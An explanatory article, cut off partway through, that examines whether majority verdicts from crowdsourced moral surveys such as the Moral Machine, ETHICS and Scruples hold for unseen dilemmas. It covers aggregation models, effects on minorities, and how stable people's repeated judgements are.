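# Do majority verdicts from crowdsourced moral surveys hold for dilemmas the surveys did not include?

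## What do large moral surveys collect, and what would it mean for their verdicts to generalise?

A crowdsourced moral survey asks many people, usually over the internet, whether the conduct it describes is right or wrong. The answers are lay judgements, since respondents are not selected for training in ethics. Psychologists use these surveys to find out what people believe. Computer scientists also use them to train language models, which are AI systems that learn to predict text. A model can learn to give the answer that most respondents gave, and it will then also answer cases that no respondent has seen.

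How much that answer is worth depends on how well majority verdicts hold for dilemmas the survey did not include. The majority verdict on a dilemma is the answer that more than half of the respondents gave, or the label that researchers derived from the respondents' answers. The consensus level is the share of respondents who agree with the majority verdict, which can be 52% or 99%. The sampled distribution is the range of dilemmas a survey draws from and how often it draws each kind.

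### Five collections

The largest collection is the Moral Machine, a game-like website about self-driving cars in unavoidable accidents. In one of its dilemmas, the brakes fail. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy inside. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million such decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Anyone could play, so the respondents selected themselves. Awad and colleagues think the sample is arguably close to the tech-savvy people who would adopt driverless cars early, and they warn policymakers not to treat its answers as final.

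A computer program generated the dilemmas, which visitors saw in sessions of 13. One dilemma in each session was entirely random. The other twelve contrasted the characters' gender, age, fitness, social status, species or number, with two dilemmas for each contrast. The program also varied at random which group would survive if the car did nothing, whether one group was riding in the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. With groups of one to five characters from a cast of 20, this gives about 26 million possible dilemmas, so each has, on average, between one and two answers.

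So despite its size, the Moral Machine contains hardly any majority verdicts on individual dilemmas. It provides averages over features such as age. Visitors spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones, which means they spared the young in roughly three out of four choices between a young group and an old one. A verdict on any particular crash has to come from a statistical model fitted to the votes.

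The other four collections consist of text. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presents ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples built to test whether language models can predict widespread moral judgements. One example, "I broke into a building", is labelled "wrong". Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a firefighter might do this blamelessly, but the labels assume ordinary circumstances. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the short cases about everyday morality in pairs, one in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and one in which the narrator does something not clearly wrong. The writers were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain who had passed a qualification test. Five other workers then labelled each case again, and the researchers kept it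 if at least four agreed.

About half of the everyday-morality cases in ETHICS are longer, up to six paragraphs, and come from "Am I the Asshole?", a forum on Reddit. People there describe something they did, usually in a quarrel, and strangers vote on whether they were in the wrong.

*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) collected 32,766 anecdotes and 626,714 judgements, all from the same forum. Forum members can answer that the anecdote's author is in the wrong, that the other person is, that everybody is, that nobody is, or that they need more information. In one anecdote, a householder says "Sorry, not interested" to a door-to-door salesperson, closes the door before the salesperson can speak, and then hears from a friend that this was rude. All seven people who voted on the anecdote blamed the salesperson.

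The median anecdote in Scruples has eight judgements, though a few have thousands. Its label is the highest-scoring of five possible answers, so fewer than half of the voters may have chosen it. Lourie and colleagues published the vote counts with the labels, which makes Scruples unusually informative about disagreement. They also released 10,000 simpler items, which are pairs of actions. At least five paid workers judged which action in each pair was less ethical. All five workers on one pair thought it worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep a toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

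ETHICS and Scruples draw on the same forum but count votes differently. ETHICS adds up the upvotes on every comment that gives a clear judgement, while Scruples counts the comments themselves, and only those that reply directly to the post. The same thread could therefore show a consensus of hundreds of votes in ETHICS and of eight in Scruples. Neither count consists of independent answers, because forum members can read one another's comments before they write.

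*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collects written rules rather than votes. It took 104,000 one-line situations from two Reddit forums, an advice column and a corpus of short stories, and asked workers to write one to five "rules of thumb" that each situation brought to mind. The resulting dataset has 292,000 rules. One Reddit title is about wanting to uninvite a former friend from a wedding because the friend criticised the marriage. It prompted three rules: whoever pays for a celebration may invite whom they like, it is reasonable to withdraw the invitation if the person is no longer a friend, and it is tacky to uninvite people.

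A worker, usually a different one, then rated each rule on a scale from "very bad" to "very good". This worker was instructed to record the rule writer's judgement rather than their own. The 292,000 rules received 365,000 classifications, so most rules reflect one writer and one classifier. The classifier also estimated what portion of people would probably agree. This guess about other people's opinions is the closest thing Social Chemistry has to a consensus level. Of the 137 workers, 89% identified as white and 94% had spent ten years or more in the United States.

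The Commonsense Norm Bank combines Social Chemistry, the short everyday cases from ETHICS, the paired actions from Scruples and two further datasets, and keeps their existing judgements unchanged. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, assembled its 1.7 million items to train Delphi, a language model that returns moral verdicts on everyday situations. Much of the dataset's size comes from rewording. In one item, Mike goes to a boxing gym to hit heavy bags, and the label is "It's fine". Another version adds that Mike has failed a big test, and another that he wants to work off the frustration. Each of these three versions also appears as a question. Other items come from negation. "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" is labelled "yes", and the same sentence with "wrong" in place of "okay" is labelled "no".

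By Jiang and colleagues' counts, about 87% of the Norm Bank's 1.7 million items derive from Social Chemistry, with roughly five items for each rule of thumb. About 3% come from ETHICS and Scruples, where several people voted on each case. A system trained on the Norm Bank therefore mostly learns what 137 American crowdworkers wrote when asked for rules. Their answers may well resemble what a majority of Americans would say, but they are not a count of Americans' opinions.

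### What a label leaves out

Suppose 10,000 people each judge two actions. Of these, 9,900 call the first action wrong, but only 5,200 call the second wrong. If the researchers keep only the majority verdict, both actions get the same label, and a model trained on those labels gets no information about how much closer the second vote was.

The lost information concerns both the dissenters, who number 100 in one case and 4,800 in the other, and how easily the verdict could have gone the other way. No survey asks 10,000 people about each case, and about five is more typical. The table gives the odds for a panel of five people who answer independently, at four levels of agreement in the population they come from.

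| Split in the population | Chance that the panel's majority contradicts the population's | Chance that at least four of the five agree |
|---|---|---|
| 52–48 | 46% | 38% |
| 75–25 | 10% | 65% |
| 90–10 | 1% | 92% |
| 99–1 | 0.001% | 99.9% |

When a panel splits 52–48, a second panel would often reverse the label even if nobody had changed their mind, whereas at 99–1 the chance of a reversal is one in 100,000. Unanimity in a small group is also weaker evidence than it looks. If only 65% of the forum would side with the householder against the salesperson, seven voters picked at random would still agree unanimously about one time in twenty.

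In Scruples, Lourie and colleagues estimated how well a perfect forecaster could predict the labels if it knew exactly what share of the community held each view but not which members had voted. On a score from 0 to 1 that weighs the five possible answers equally, the forecaster would reach only about 0.71 on the anecdotes. It would fall short because labels rest on a handful of votes, not because it lacked moral understanding.

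They also trained the same language models once on the majority labels and once on the full vote shares. The models trained on the shares predicted the spread of opinion slightly better. For the stronger model, cross-entropy on the anecdotes, a measure of prediction error, was 1.027 with the shares and 1.043 with the majority labels. The shares are rough because the median number of votes per anecdote was eight, so a small gain is about what one would expect.

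### Filtering out the contested cases

ETHICS avoids most of this problem by leaving out contested cases. Hendrycks and colleagues state that its examples are not ambiguous moral dilemmas. They told the Mechanical Turk writers to produce clear cases, dropped those on which the relabelling panel disagreed, and kept a Reddit post only if it had at least 100 votes and 95% of them agreed. They also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and removed highly political or sexual posts. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset with the same categories, also excludes examples that received conflicting evaluations.

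Filtering out disputed cases is reasonable if the aim is to check whether a model has grasped basic morality, because that test needs an answer key people agree on. But the filter is applied before any test is run, so a high score covers only cases where nearly everybody already agrees. The score can't show how the model would do on the salesperson at the door, let alone on euthanasia.

The two filters in ETHICS also differ in strictness. A case that divides people evenly has a better than one-in-three chance of passing a panel of five (see the last column of the table), and its label would then look as firm as any other. Probably few such cases reached a panel, because the writers were aiming for clear ones. The Reddit threshold of 95% among 100 or more votes is much harder to pass by luck.

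Hendrycks and colleagues kept about 1,000 of the contested Reddit posts, those with 40% to 60% agreement, as a separate set without labels. They used it to check whether a model's confidence drops when people disagree. They tried three models from 2018 and 2019, and the best scored 69% at separating contested posts from clear ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

A dataset can lack disagreement even if nobody decides to remove it. Social Chemistry has no agreement filter, and its workers could record conflicting rules, as they did for the wedding, but they often didn't. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022), which reused the situations from "Am I the Asshole?", found that most had rules supporting only one side of the judgement. Its researchers had to create the opposing rules by replacing the judgement words with their opposites.

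### Five kinds of generalisation

A majority verdict can "generalise" in at least five senses, and it may do so in one but not another.

- Another occasion. A visitor who spared the three passengers in the brake-failure dilemma faces the identical dilemma a month later.
- New wording or framing. The salesperson, and not the householder, tells the story of the closed door.
- New combinations of known features. People have judged killing a bear and have judged pleasing a child, and now somebody kills a bear to please a child (the example is Jiang and colleagues').
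- New kinds of dilemma. The car cannot tell whether the shape on the road is a child or a dog, whereas in the Moral Machine every character's identity and fate is certain.
- New populations. Workers in India judge the ETHICS cases that British and North American workers had settled; on the short everyday cases their majority matched 93.9% of the labels.

The Moral Machine is useful for studying combinations of features, because its program recombines the same few features millions of times. It is nearly useless for studying how one person judges the same dilemma again, because with 26 million possible dilemmas a visitor almost never sees one twice. The Indian result covers only cases that had already passed the agreement filter, so it doesn't show what happens in cases that divided the first group.

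Researchers usually test a trained model by setting aside some items from the dataset, training on the rest, and measuring how often the model gets the unseen items right. The 92.8% accuracy that Jiang and colleagues report for Delphi comes from a held-out test of this kind. The unseen items come from the same writers, forums and filters as the training items, so the test covers only part of the list. Some will contain new wording or new combinations, but new kinds of dilemma and new populations require an out-of-distribution test, on items that differ in kind from anything in the training set. No test of a model can establish whether people would give the same verdicts on another occasion, which requires asking them again.

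## How do votes on sampled dilemmas become a verdict on a new one?

Suppose a driverless car must kill either a child crossing against the signal or two elderly people crossing legally. A survey may have thousands of votes on choices between children and the elderly, between large and small groups, and involving jaywalkers, but none on this crash. To get a verdict, researchers have to assume something about how these preferences combine.

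### Average effects

The usual summary of such votes is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the average change in how often people choose an option when one of its features changes. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, proposed it for conjoint experiments. In these, respondents choose between options that differ in several ways at once, such as two election candidates of different party, age and sex. It remains the key quantity in the field, according to *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026). For a feature A that an option either has (1) or lacks (0), Imai (2020), in *Conjoint Controversy*, writes it as

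$$\mathbb{E}\{Y_i([1BC],[A'B'C']) - Y_i([0BC],[A'B'C'])\}$$

Here Y equals 1 if respondent i chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. B and C are the first option's other features, and the primed letters are the rival's features. E is the average over the first option's other features, the rival's features and the respondents.

The Moral Machine's version compares two groups directly. For instance, the 49-point advantage of the young is an average over everything else the program varied.

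That average depends on the mix of other features in the survey. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, analysed 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions between two groups of pedestrians. When there was no crossing signal and the car was heading for a man, with a dog as the alternative, 79% of respondents saved the man. When a criminal replaced the man, 44% saved the criminal. With no change in respondents' opinions, a survey that used only ordinary men in this dilemma would report a 58-point preference for humans over dogs. If half of the men were criminals, it would report a 23-point preference for humans, and if all of them were, it would report a 12-point preference for dogs.

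Imai notes that when features interact, the AMCE depends on how often each feature value appears, and advises against making all values equally frequent without a reason. Real crashes don't occur in the Moral Machine's proportions, so an average from the website may not hold for real crashes, even if it is measured perfectly.

A further difficulty is that an AMCE can point away from what most people want. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, prove this for elections. Imai reproduces their example, in which five voters rank four candidates:

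| Rank | Three voters | Two voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Republican man | Democratic woman |
| 2 | Republican woman | Republican woman |
| 3 | Democratic man | Democratic man |
| 4 | Democratic woman | Republican man |

Within each party, the man beats the woman by three votes to two. But if every candidate faces every other, the men collect 14 votes and the women 16, and the AMCE of being a man is −1/15, or about −7 percentage points. The three voters who prefer the man care mostly about party and use sex only to break ties, whereas the other two rank every woman above every man. The AMCE combines the direction of a preference with its strength, so the two voters with strong preferences about sex outweigh the three with weak ones.

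Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, joined by Bansak, replied that the AMCE measures a feature's effect on a candidate's average vote share, and that they had always meant it that way. Imai says the two camps agree on the mathematics and disagree only about which quantity is useful for studying elections. A majority verdict depends on whether a share exceeds one half, so the objection matters more for moral surveys than for election research.

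Large effects leave less room for this kind of reversal. If visitors choose the young in 74.5% of all decisions, the majority can favor the old in at most about half of the dilemmas, and only if those votes are close and everybody saves the young in all the rest. Agrawal and colleagues tabulate 24 simple dilemmas that set a child against an old person, and the child's side wins all of them. A weak preference, such as the one for sparing pedestrians over passengers, is a much poorer guide to who wins in a given crash.

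### A voting system for crashes

Even reliable averages don't by themselves give a verdict on the child and the two elderly people. We can't simply add the percentage points, because a few large effects would take the total past 100. An additive utility model avoids this problem by giving each feature a fixed weight, summing the weights to score each option, and converting the difference between two scores into a probability of choice.

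Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a complete four-step procedure on such a model. They intend it for emergencies in which the car cannot avoid causing harm and the law does not settle what to do.

1. Collect choices between pairs of options. The researchers used 18,254,285 Moral Machine decisions by 1,303,778 voters.
2. Fit a separate set of weights to each voter's choices. There are 23 features: the number of each of the 20 characters, the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.
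3. Average the weights over all voters.
4. When a new dilemma comes up, score each option with the averaged weights and choose the highest.

The averaging happens in advance, because a car about to crash has no time to consult 1.3 million models.

For the second step they use the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which treats a person's liking for an option as partly random. Each time a voter considers option x, its utility is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_x$ and variance ½, and the voter chooses the option with the higher draw. The difference between two independent draws has variance 1, so the probability of choosing x over z is

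$$P(x \succ z) = \Phi(\mu_x - \mu_z)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If the means are equal the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 gives x an 84% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 98%. Additivity enters through the mean, $\mu_x = \beta \cdot x$, which multiplies each feature of the option by the voter's weight for it and adds up the results.

The fitting procedure looks for the weights β that make the voter's actual choices most probable. If the voter chose option $X_j$ over $Z_j$ in comparison j, it maximises

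$$\sum_j \log \Phi\big(\beta \cdot (X_j - Z_j)\big)$$

This function is concave, so a computer searching for its maximum can't get stuck on a lower peak, which makes the calculation practical for a million voters. Reward models for chatbots commonly use a closely related formula.

The table uses invented weights to show how a population of three would choose between sparing the child and sparing the two elderly people. A positive weight favours sparing a person, and the elderly weight counts twice because there are two elderly people.

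| | Child | Elderly person | Crossing illegally | Score for the child | Score for the elderly pair | Chance of sparing the child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 21% |
| Voter 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 21% |
| Voter 3 | 2.7 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 97% |
| Average weights | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 54% |

With the averaged weights the child scores 1.1 and the elderly pair 1.0, so the car spares the child. But two of the three voters would probably have spared the pair, and the child's expected share of the vote is 46.5%. The third voter's large weight for children raises the child's average score above the pair's.

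This model gives larger weights to people who answer consistently, so somebody who saves the child every time gets larger weights than somebody who wavers. Averaging the weights therefore treats consistency as if it were strength of feeling. The result resembles the election example, where a determined minority outweighed a lukewarm majority.

### What the theorems guarantee

Noothigattu and colleagues prove three results about their procedure. One concerns the choice of voting rule, which often matters a great deal. Plurality counts first places, the Borda count gives an option a point for every option ranked below it, and the Copeland rule counts head-to-head victories. These rules can elect different winners from the same ballots. But if a population follows the Thurstone–Mosteller model, the option with the highest mean utility wins or ties under all three, and under any other rule that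 treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never hurts an option's result when a voter ranks it higher.

Removing losing options can change the winner of a vote. Suppose half of the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. The Borda count elects x. If u and v then drop out, it elects y, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y. Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that this cannot happen in a Thurstone–Mosteller population under the Borda or Copeland rule. They call this property stability. It matters for a car because the available manoeuvres differ from crash to crash.

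The remaining result justifies averaging the voters' weights. Among all single sets of weights, the average produces utilities closest to the mean of the voters' utilities. Closeness here is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify the difference between two probability distributions. Noothigattu and colleagues would have preferred to match the voters' rankings, but found no straightforward way to compute the best weights for that, so they matched utilities as a proxy. The invented example shows how the weights that best match the voters' utilities may not best match their rankings.

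These results are mathematical and describe a model population. After the third step, everyone in the model shares one set of weights and differs from the others only by random noise. It is unsurprising that reasonable voting rules give the same result for such a population, since it has no factions. Whether real voters resemble this population is an empirical question.

### How far the system has been tested

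Noothigattu and colleagues tested the averaging step on the Moral Machine data, though only against the voter models they had fitted. They drew voters at random, used each voter's model to rank the options, combined the rankings with the Borda count, and compared the winner with the option that scored highest under the averaged weights. Across 3,000 test dilemmas, the two matched 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% of the time with ten. Reversals like the one in the table therefore seem rare, provided the individual models are about right.

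The researchers could not run the corresponding test of the learning step, because nobody knows which option the actual 1.3 million voters would choose in each test dilemma. They instead tested this step on simulated voters whose true weights they had set. With 20 voters, ten features, five options and 30 comparisons per voter, the fitted weights gave the same winner as the true weights 84.3% of the time. With 100 comparisons per voter, the figure rose to 92.4%. Doubling the features to 20 cut the 30-comparison figure to 74.6%.

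The Moral Machine provides about 14 comparisons per voter, too few to determine the weights of 23 features, so many different sets of weights would fit the same voter equally well. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that the individual models may be inaccurate but expect much of the noise to cancel out across voters. Their simulations give this some support, since increasing the number of voters from 20 to 40 raised the 30-comparison figure to 89.3%. They also report that later work by Kim and colleagues predicted choices better by assuming that all voters' weights come from a common distribution, which allows everyone's answers to inform each voter's model.

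Asking each person more questions also helps. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a related project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, in which a few dozen staff, volunteers, donors and recipients compared organisations that might receive donated food. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the fitted models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy. These participants knew the work and had a stake in the outcome, so their answers are a much better starting point than the 13 given by a Moral Machine visitor.

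Averaging cancels only random errors. If people do not judge by adding up features, every voter's model contains the same mistake, and averaging a million models does not remove it.

### When features interact

On average, the additive formula captures most of what anyone could predict about individual choices in dilemmas that combine familiar features in new ways. Agrawal and colleagues fitted a single additive model to their 15.2 million decisions, with a weight for each character plus penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. On dilemmas left out of the fitting, it correctly predicted 75.6% of individual choices. A neural network that could represent any interaction between the features predicted 76.8%. Because people disagree, even someone who knew the actual vote on every dilemma would have been right only 80.4% of the time.

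But the remaining errors are concentrated in particular kinds of dilemma, and in some of these the model predicts the wrong majority. Suppose the car can stay in its lane and kill a person who is crossing illegally, or swerve and kill an animal that is crossing legally. The additive model adds the penalty for swerving to the penalty for jaywalking, and the sum outweighs the difference in value between a person and an animal. In the dilemma where its prediction differed most from the neural network's, it predicted that 70% of respondents would kill the person, but only 30% of the 2,541 respondents did. Most of them seem to have followed a rule that people come before animals whatever the circumstances, and no set of weights in the original model can express that rule.

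When Agrawal and colleagues added that rule, the model began to make errors on dilemmas involving criminals, because many respondents did not extend the rule to them. In six versions of a choice between a criminal and a dog, between 37% and 56% of Moral Machine respondents saved the criminal. In a new sample on Mechanical Turk, 63% to 78% did. In three of the six versions, most Moral Machine respondents saved the dog while most Mechanical Turk respondents saved the criminal, so these verdicts would have been poor guides to how a different group would judge the same dilemma.

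Additivity also implies that whatever appears on both sides cancels out. A choice between a girl and an old woman should come out the same if another woman is added to each side. This nearly holds when the child's side is crossing legally or there is no signal, with the vote shifting by at most three points. When the child's side is crossing illegally, adding the women lowers the share who save that side from 64–72% to 52–61%, depending on the version. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse a child for jaywalking but blame an adult. A majority still saves the child's side in every version, though it is as small as 52%.

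The follow-up experiment found a significant difference in three of the four versions predicted to show one. Its published results, as labelled, show the share rising when the adult appears, but the text describes a fall. The column headings may be swapped, but for now the evidence for the direction of the effect comes from the Moral Machine votes.

A different interaction held up better. When the car was heading for a man and the alternative was a woman, 19% of Moral Machine respondents saved the man if the crossing had no signal, well below the 39% expected from the midpoint between legal and illegal crossing. They treated him almost as if he were jaywalking. When the car was heading for the woman, the midpoint was accurate to within one percentage point. In the Mechanical Turk sample, the midpoint for the man was 25% and the actual figure was 14%, again a significant gap in the same direction.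 So a model can fail even on a case that lies between two cases in its data.

Agrawal and colleagues added features to their additive model until it matched the neural network's 76.8%, which took it from 22 weights to roughly 200. They found the missing features by looking at where the two models disagreed, and they trusted the network because it had learned from millions of votes on similar dilemmas. This method works only for the kinds of dilemma the survey sampled. For any other kind, there are no votes to train the network on, so researchers would have no warning that the additive model was wrong.

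The model can't represent some dilemmas. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that the Moral Machine's features leave out probabilities and degrees of harm. If the child would probably escape with a broken leg while the elderly pair would certainly die, none of the 23 weights applies. An engineer could multiply the weight for a death by its probability, but no voter has endorsed that step.

A direct vote can still be wrong. In one Moral Machine dilemma, 99.4% of 649 recorded responses were to kill a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive to save a dog and three cats. Agrawal and colleagues found 44 closely similar dilemmas, in which between 11% and 26% of respondents chose to kill the people. They attributed the odd result to noise; one person may have answered repeatedly. The additive model had predicted 11.5%, which is a far better estimate of what people think than the recorded vote.

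### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, asked what happens to Noothigattu and colleagues' procedure when the population contains factions. Their deliberately simple model has two groups. Everyone in a group has the same weights, and each group reports its weights directly. Each group's weights form an arrow of length one, so the groups differ only in the direction of their arrows. Dilemmas come evenly from all directions, so the share on which the groups disagree equals the angle between the arrows divided by 180 degrees.

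The averaged arrow lies between the two groups' arrows, nearer to the majority's. Feffer and colleagues find that the minority wins less than its proportional share of the disputes, and that the shortfall grows as the angle between the arrows widens. If the minority is 30% and the arrows are at right angles, the groups disagree on half of all dilemmas and the minority wins 26% of those disputes. At 150 degrees, they disagree on five-sixths of dilemmas and the minority wins about 13% of the disputes.

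Whether winning 26% of disputes is too little for the minority depends on what the system is for. Feffer and colleagues judge it by proportionality, under which a group of 30% should get its way in 30% of disputes, so 26% falls slightly short. If people voted separately on every dilemma, the minority would win none. For somebody who wants the averaged weights to reproduce majority verdicts, the 26% is therefore an error rate, equal to 13% of all dilemmas in the right-angle case. The 98.2% agreement that Noothigattu and colleagues measured suggests that Moral Machine voters, at least as modelled, are much less divided than this.

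The minority does worse when people report strategically. If the minority reports its true weights, the majority can exaggerate its own in the opposite direction, so that the average is exactly what the majority wants. The minority can exaggerate in turn, and sometimes the process never settles. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever it settles on fixed reports that neither group wants to change, the majority wins every dispute.

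Visitors to a website about imaginary crashes have little reason to misreport their preferences, but they would have more if they knew a manufacturer would install the result in its cars. One remedy is to pick a voter at random and use that person's weights, which gives each group a chance proportional to its size and removes any reason to lie. Feffer and colleagues find serious shortcomings in this method too. Random selection would be hard to explain to the family of someone killed by a car that followed a stranger's preferences.

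### Majorities that contradict one another

The difficulties so far come from noise, missing interactions or the way the procedure combines voters. Another problem remains even if everybody answers every question honestly and consistently.

Suppose three people are judging a broken promise. They agree that breaking it was acceptable only if somebody had pressured the promiser into making it (P) and nobody was relying on it (Q).

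| | P: made under pressure | Q: nobody relied on it | P and Q: acceptable to break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Person 2 | yes | no | no |
| Person 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each person's row is consistent, but the bottom row is not. Two of the three people accept P, two accept Q, and two reject the combination, so anyone who held all three majority views would contradict themselves.

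Now consider whether the person who broke the promise owes an apology. All three agree that an apology is due only if breaking the promise was wrong. The majority's views on P and Q imply that it was acceptable and no apology is due, but the majority's view of the promise as a whole implies that it was wrong and an apology is due. The survey is complete and contains no errors, but it doesn't determine the answer, so somebody has to decide whether the majority's reasons or its conclusion should count.

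Choices between options can clash in a similar way, and *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) shows how to translate such voting problems into problems about judgements. If one voter ranks three options a, b, c, another ranks them b, c, a, and a third ranks them c, a, b, then majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, which is called a Condorcet cycle. An additive utility model gives each option a score, and if a scores above b and b above c, then a must score above c. The model will therefore contradict at least one of the three majorities, however many votes go into it.

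Noothigattu and colleagues' system avoids contradictions by reducing everyone's preferences to a single set of weights. Its verdicts are therefore consistent across every possible crash, but some may differ from what most people would have chosen. The examples show that such conflicts are possible, but not how common they are in real surveys.

### Keeping the number of cases small

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by using so few kinds of case that people can judge them all. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a study by Freedman and colleagues on kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Freedman and colleagues asked 289 workers on Mechanical Turk to compare eight simplified types of patient. Eight types form only 28 pairs, few enough for a survey to ask about every one. Researchers then don't have to guess how features combine when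 they compare two types of patient. If people excuse something in a young patient that they hold against an old one, the votes already reflect it.

The verdicts also play a modest role. The exchange first finds the plans that match the most patients, and uses the survey's weights only to choose among plans that tie.

Even so, the procedure has to go beyond what people answered. A real patient must first fit one of the eight types. The algorithm then adds up the weights of the patients in each plan, although the weights describe how often people prefer one type to another. Noothigattu and colleagues regard this as the study's main limitation. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, it does not follow that treating the young patient is worth nine times as much. Suppose one plan treats patients with weights 9 and 1, and another treats two patients with weight 4 each.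 The algorithm picks the first plan, by 10 to 8, but people's choices between single patients don't establish that they would pick it too.

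## Do the same people give the same verdict when asked again?

Surveys about who should get a kidney or how driverless cars should behave almost always question each person once. If someone would favour one patient on Monday and the other on Thursday, the researchers record only one of those answers. Response stability is how often a person gives the same answer when researchers repeat a dilemma.

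### Ten sessions on who gets the kidney

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, recruited 30 people online for one study and 82 for another, and invited them to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of fictional patients and chose which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney. Six of the pairs appeared in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' left and right positions and reordered their features to make these pairs harder to recognise. Many participants dropped out, so the results cover only those who answered at least half of the questions, 19 people in the smaller study and 52 in the larger.

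In one repeated pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life, has an elderly dependent and has waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents and has waited three years. They also differ in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. Participants chose patient A 52.9% of the time.

For each pair of patients, the researchers calculated the percentage of times a participant chose the patient they picked more often. The lowest possible score is 50%.

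| Repeated pairs | Share of choices for the more popular patient | Average response stability |
|---|---|---|
| Six clear pairs | 99% or more | about 99% |
| Two pairs meant to be controversial | 92% | 94–95% |
| Contested pair | 72% | 88% |
| Contested pair | 63% | 86% |
| Contested pair | 59% | 90% |
| Contested pair | 53% | 86% |

Boerstler and colleagues report instability of 10–18% on controversial pairs in their abstract, but the averages for the four controversial pairs range from 10% to 14%. Individuals varied widely. Some chose each patient in a pair about equally often, and only five of the 52 people in the larger study never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

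The 99% stability on clear pairs mostly follows from the lopsided vote. When 99% of all choices go to one patient, people can't have switched between patients very often. The contested pairs are more informative. If everyone had chosen at random, stability on the 53–47 pair would have been about 59% over 20 answers. It was actually 86%, so most of the disagreement was between people with fairly settled preferences.

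### What goes with a changed answer

Misclicks probably don't explain the changes, because participants in the larger study had to confirm each choice and went back less than 2% of the time. Haste doesn't seem to explain them either. On the 53–47 pair, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they stuck to it. The amount of information doesn't seem to be the cause either, since one of the clear pairs differed in five features, as many as the contested pairs, and still had 99% stability.

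The best predictor of switching was how similarly the participant valued the two patients. Boerstler and colleagues measured this by fitting an additive utility model to each person's choices and comparing the two patients' scores. The closer the scores on a contested pair, the more often the person switched (the rank correlation between score difference and stability was 0.54). They call such choices difficult, but they inferred the difficulty from the scores and did not ask participants about it. They also fitted the model partly to the repeated pairs, so switching on a pair would itself bring its two scores closer together.

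Other evidence makes the link more credible. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) fitted the weights only to pairs that did not repeat and found the same relationship. In a study of environmental valuation, *Choice Consistency and Preference Stability in Test-Retests*, Brouwer, Logar and Sheremet (2016) found that people repeated their choices more often when they felt certain of them. Some people may change their answers because they are indifferent between the options, so an unstable answer may not express a value at all.

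To look for changes in how people decide, Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each participant's choices in each session and had every model predict the choice on all 5.76 million possible pairs. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, compared with 73.4% for models of different people, so participants seemed to agree with themselves only slightly more than with each other.

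That comparison probably makes people look less consistent than they are. Each session's model was trained on about 60 answers, whereas the models used to compare different people were trained on all of a person's sessions. Boerstler and colleagues partly corrected for this with an invented participant who applied a fixed list of rules without exception. Models of that participant's sessions agreed on 88.6% of pairs, nine points above the 79.6% for real people. The researchers take this gap as evidence that real people change their decision process from session to session. But people with fixed priorities would also score lower than the invented participant if they wavered on close calls.

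Keswani and colleagues ran a larger version of the same experiment, with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% depending on the pair, and was higher where the patients' advantages were more evenly balanced. Models of one person's sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). The more consistent participants also relied more heavily on a single feature as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that this could reflect either fatigue or clearer priorities, and that one can't tell which from the choices alone.

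When the researchers trained a neural network on each participant's answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people with unstable answers and unstable models than for people stable on both measures. Some of that error is unavoidable, because no model can match both answers from someone who judges the same dilemma differently the second time.

### Sacrificing one to save five

In the kidney studies, people choose between two patients. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, tested sacrificial dilemmas, in which causing one person's death would save five others. Their 288 participants, nearly all British, rated six such acts on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". They rated the same acts again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed.

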